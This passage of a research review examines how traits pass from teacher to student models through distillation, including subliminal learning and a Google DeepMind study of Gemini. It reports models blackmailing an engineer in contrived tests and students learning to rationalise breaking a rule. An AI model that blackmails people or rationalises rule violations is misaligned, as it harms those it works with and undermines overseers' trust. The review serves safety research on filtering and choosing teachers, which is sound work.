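| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Every row is well above chance, so shared starting weights are not necessary, but they make a large difference. The strongest results between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's language. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested larger models and found no transfer between OLMo and Qwen in either direction. After training on numbers from a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats, the OLMo student chose cats 1.7% of the time, compared with 1.5% before.

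Researchers also disagree about what carries the signal. In earlier work, shuffling a teacher's numbers mostly destroyed the effect, which suggests that their order matters. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) explains this by treating the teacher as close to a random network, in which a trait changes the output in ways unrelated to meaning. Tang and colleagues instead recorded only how often each number came first in the teacher's lists, then drew new numbers at random with those frequencies. Students based on Pythia still acquired 40% to 92% of the preference, but students based on OLMo acquired only 5% to 36%.

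More useful traits can pass this way too. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), training on unrelated text from a teacher that was good at counting letters raised a student's accuracy at that task from 27.3% to 59.8%, though students never matched their teachers. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a trait can also pass through the scores that a judge model gives in RL, though this happened inconsistently across the 48 combinations tested.

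### When the teacher scores the student's own text

On-policy distillation can pass on a teacher's traits even though the student writes all the training text, because the student also learns from the teacher's probabilities for words that don't appear in that text. Tang and colleagues gave teachers a preference for bears by fine-tuning them on invented documents, then had students continue ordinary web text. They removed text that mentioned bears or related words. The preference still passed to the student in 26 of 30 pairings of different models, including some between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. A few hundred distinct texts, used repeatedly, produced about 90% of the effect of 20,000.

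Part of the signal was fairly direct. Transfer fell sharply when the researchers limited the loss to the teacher's ten most likely tokens and left out animal names. It almost vanished in one direction between two Pythia models of different sizes, but some remained when the same model was both teacher and student. Leaving out trait-related words may therefore help against a preference for bears, but no short list of words covers flattery or dishonesty.

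### Three traits in Gemini

A preference planted for an experiment is a poor guide to how often real teachers pass on real faults. In June 2026, Google DeepMind published a study of three traits that Gemini 3 Flash shows after SFT and that some other models lack. The first is blackmail in a contrived test, similar to the one in which Claude 4 models blackmailed an engineer. The second is doubting that it is really 2026, which Gemini sometimes does when asked to summarise documents from that year. The third is negative emotion, which the team scored from 0 to 10 after repeatedly telling the model it was wrong.

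The researchers had noticed that removing examples of a trait from SFT data often failed to remove the trait from the model. To find out why, they compared Gemini's training with that of Olmo 3, an open model that does not show these traits after SFT. They took 10,000 random prompts from Olmo's training data and paired them with four sets of answers. One was Olmo's original set, written by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 each wrote one of the others. The researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy of Gemini 3 Flash on each set, starting from a version that had only been pre-trained.

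The student trained on Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers showed more blackmail and more doubt about the date than the student trained on Olmo's answers. The prompts and starting weights were identical, so the answers must have caused most of the difference. Among students trained on Gemini, Kimi and GLM answers, those whose teachers showed more of a trait generally showed more of it too.

Negative emotion, by contrast, fell when the team switched from Gemini's own training prompts to Olmo's, and the choice of teacher made little further difference. Olmo also showed less negative emotion than Gemini after training on the same data, which suggests that pre-training also contributes.

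An inability to notice opportunities for blackmail does not fully explain the better behaviour of Gemini trained on Olmo's answers. Olmo itself almost never noticed them, but this student noticed them only slightly less often than the other students, and when it did, it was the least likely to blackmail.

### Replacing answers and deleting them

The team next looked for the examples responsible. It used a judge model to find prompts on which either Gemini's or Olmo's answer mentioned a date (734 of the 10,000) and prompts on which either answer involved role-play (540). It then changed only the answers to those prompts. The results had the same form for disbelief of the date, using the first set, and for blackmail, using the second:

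| Answers to the small set | Answers to all other prompts | Trait in the student |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's | Olmo's | Present |
| Olmo's | Gemini's | Absent |
| None, prompts deleted | Gemini's | Almost unchanged |

Finding and deleting the 734 date-related examples would have done almost nothing to remove the trait, whereas having another model answer the same prompts would have removed it. Replacement answers train the student directly on how it should behave, while after deletion its behaviour depends on how it generalizes from the remaining answers.

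Blackmail was easier to cause than disbelief of the date. Almost every set of Gemini answers that the team added to Olmo's data increased blackmail, including a set of answers to only 89 prompts that one of the models had refused. Google DeepMind suggests that Gemini blackmails because it is inclined to role-play, and that a student that learns to role-play also learns to blackmail. Only answers to the date-related prompts affected disbelief of the date, which otherwise rose smoothly with the share of Gemini answers.

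### Which explanations remain

Training on different answers to the same prompts removed both blackmail and disbelief of the date, so pre-training had not made these traits permanent, and the prompts alone did not produce them.

Subliminal learning is also an unlikely cause. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash have different starting weights, and in most experiments traits pass weakly or not at all between such models. Tang and colleagues have since found some transfer between unrelated models, which makes this argument less decisive, but most of their effects in that setting were small. The students' rates also didn't simply approach those of their teachers: students doubted the date less than their teachers did, but blackmailed more. Finally, subliminal learning wouldn't require prompts about dates to pass on a trait about dates.

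That leaves two main possibilities. The remaining data may contain mild versions of the trait that a filter can't detect, such as a passing remark about what year it is, and the student may generalise from those. Or the student may infer from all the answers together what kind of assistant would write them, then behave like that assistant in other ways.

A simplified calculation shows how the second process would defeat a filter. Suppose the student initially considers two characters equally likely, one that doubts the date and one that doesn't. Each of 10,000 Gemini answers is 0.1% more likely to come from the doubting character, so together they make the odds about 22,000 to 1 in favour of that character. Deleting 734 answers lowers the odds only to about 10,500 to 1. But if another teacher answers those 734 prompts, and each answer is 5% less likely to come from the doubting character,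 the odds turn overwhelmingly against that character. In the experiment, disbelief of the date changed gradually, so the calculation exaggerates how suddenly behaviour would switch.

The student can't be adopting a single "Gemini" personality as a whole, because the three traits responded differently to the same changes. Google DeepMind doesn't say which of the two explanations is right, and both could be true.

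### The same effect in open models

A later replication used openly available models and 20,000 prompts from Olmo's training data. Teacher and student came from different families, which makes subliminal learning less likely. In the blackmail experiment, the teacher was Gemma 4 31B, which blackmailed almost every time, and the student was NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super:

| Training | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
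| None | 4.7% |
| Gemma's answers | 25.8% |
| Gemma's answers, role-play prompts deleted | 26.2% |
| Gemma's answers, role-play prompts answered by Qwen3.5-9B | 8.7% |

The role-play prompts were only 4.2% of the data. As in the Gemini study, deleting them made no difference, but replacing the answers to them removed most of the effect.

Negative emotion passed from Gemma 3 27B to a Qwen model that had little training beyond pre-training. Even after a filter removed the roughly 1,000 examples with any trace of it, the student averaged 0.68 on the ten-point scale. Removing nearly twice as many examples lowered the score only to 0.63, well above that of a student taught by Llama. The choice of teacher therefore mattered here, unlike in the Gemini study.

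The student might have expressed negative emotion because it identified as Gemma and imitated what it had learned about Gemma's moods. To test this, the researcher removed every training answer that mentioned Google or Gemma. The student no longer identified itself as Gemma, but it expressed just as much negative emotion. If students do infer a character from their training data, they can evidently do so without seeing its name there.

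### Learning to rationalise

One fault in how models reason is motivated reasoning, in which a model chooses an action first and then constructs a justification for it. *Motivated reasoning can transfer through supervised distillation* (Koghuashvili, 30 November 2026) used a version of Qwen3.5-9B that had been trained to favour gambles and sometimes rationalised its choices. Three students were trained on this model's reasoning and answers, and three on those of the original Qwen3.5-9B.

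Each teacher supplied three datasets. The first contained dilemmas in which the model was free to gamble or take a guaranteed reward. The second contained dilemmas in which a rule required the model to take the guaranteed reward. The third was 90% everyday tasks and 10% dilemmas with that rule. Students of the motivated reasoner learned to rationalise breaking the rule, and Koghuashvili also confirmed the transfer in students based on Gemma and Llama.

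RL can teach a model to rationalise, and a student can then acquire the habit through SFT alone. This could happen even with the dilemmas in which both choices were allowed. No answer in that dataset breaks a rule, so a filter for violations would have had nothing to remove. Developers who distil a skill from a model trained with RL need to check the student for rationalising, even if every example looks acceptable.

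### When traits stay behind

A student does not automatically take over its teacher's traits. In the open replication, the smaller Qwen model did not pick up blackmail from Gemma, and its rate stayed between 0% and 1%. A 3-billion-parameter Llama did not noticeably pick it up either, but that model was too weak to follow the scenario, so its low rate is poor evidence that it had learned better behaviour.

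A company called CTGT reports a more informative failure to transfer. Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026), in *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, trained GPT-OSS-120B on financial reasoning by DeepSeek V4 Flash, a Chinese model that avoids or softens answers on topics sensitive to the Chinese government. They tested it on pairs of similar questions, such as one about the famine during China's Great Leap Forward and one about the Soviet famine in Ukraine. Four judge models scored each answer for censorship from 0 to 100. The gap between the two scores separates political avoidance from a general reluctance to discuss hard subjects. These are the averages for 76 political pairs:

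| Model | China-sensitive question | Matched question | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, the teacher | 71.21 | 25.76 | +45.45 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, original | 15.75 | 15.32 | +0.43 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, taught by DeepSeek | 14.08 | 15.49 | −1.39 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, taught by itself | 15.45 | 15.24 | +0.26 |

DeepSeek's student was no more censored than the original model. CTGT has a commercial interest in this result because it released its own distilled models with the study and promotes them to financial firms. In Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, Gorlla describes people in regulated industries as "stuck in paralysis" over getting such models approved. The company did publish its questions, scoring instructions and models, so others can check the measurements.

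In the online discussion *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it*, one reader asked why anyone would expect censorship to transfer to the student, since the company had said its training data contained no China-sensitive content.

In the open replication, the researcher trained a Llama base model on general answers from Qwen3.5-9B, after removing the four answers in 20,000 that a classifier flagged as China-sensitive. The student still denied about 35% of documented facts in a test on sensitive Chinese topics, compared with about 1% before training and about 44% for its teacher.

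Two differences may explain why one student inherited censorship and the other did not. CTGT's data covered only finance, while the replication used a broad mixture of requests. GPT-OSS-120B had also been through post-training and had a settled way of answering political questions, whereas the Llama model learned how an assistant behaves from Qwen's answers alone. If this is right, a post-trained model that learns one narrow skill from a flawed teacher is less likely to inherit the teacher's flaws than a model that learns all its behaviour as an assistant from such a teacher. No experiment has yet varied these two factors separately.

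### Choosing a teacher and correcting it first

Given these results, choosing the right teacher matters at least as much as filtering its answers when correcting a fault. Filtering still removes bad examples that the student would otherwise copy directly, as in the curated SFT described earlier. But it did little to keep students from picking up blackmail, disbelief of the date, negative emotion or censorship when the remaining answers came from a teacher with the trait.

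Testing the teacher is sensible, but its score may not predict the student's. Tang and colleagues trained several teachers on documents that contained the same statements in different places. The teachers showed about the same preference for bears, but those trained with the statements at the start of the documents passed on much less of it than those trained with the statements at the end. Developers therefore need to test the student as well, including for traits unrelated to the original fault.

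When no available teacher is free of faults, a second teacher can answer the prompts that the first one handles badly. In the censorship experiment with Llama, the researcher added 660 questions about China to the 20,000 general prompts. The student denied 48% of the facts when Qwen answered the new questions, but about 5% when a more honest model answered them, even though Qwen still wrote all the other answers. To use a second teacher this way, developers have to guess which prompts matter, which can be difficult because links such as the one between role-play and blackmail are not obvious in advance.

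A model can sometimes avoid picking up another model's traits by training on its own output. In CTGT's study, GPT-OSS-120B learned equally well from its own corrected reasoning and from DeepSeek's in every repetition. A student can learn this way only if it can produce good answers with some help.

Students can inherit corrections from a teacher as well as faults. Google DeepMind notes that once developers have given a teacher a behaviour, for example through RL, they can pass it to later models more easily. SafeLM's students, for instance, became safer by learning from it. Developers who plan to train several models on one teacher's answers can therefore correct the teacher and have it write the answers again, instead of repairing each student separately. Any fault they miss will reach the students too, as it did when ROPD's repaired model answered about as many harmful requests as the original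 model that taught it.
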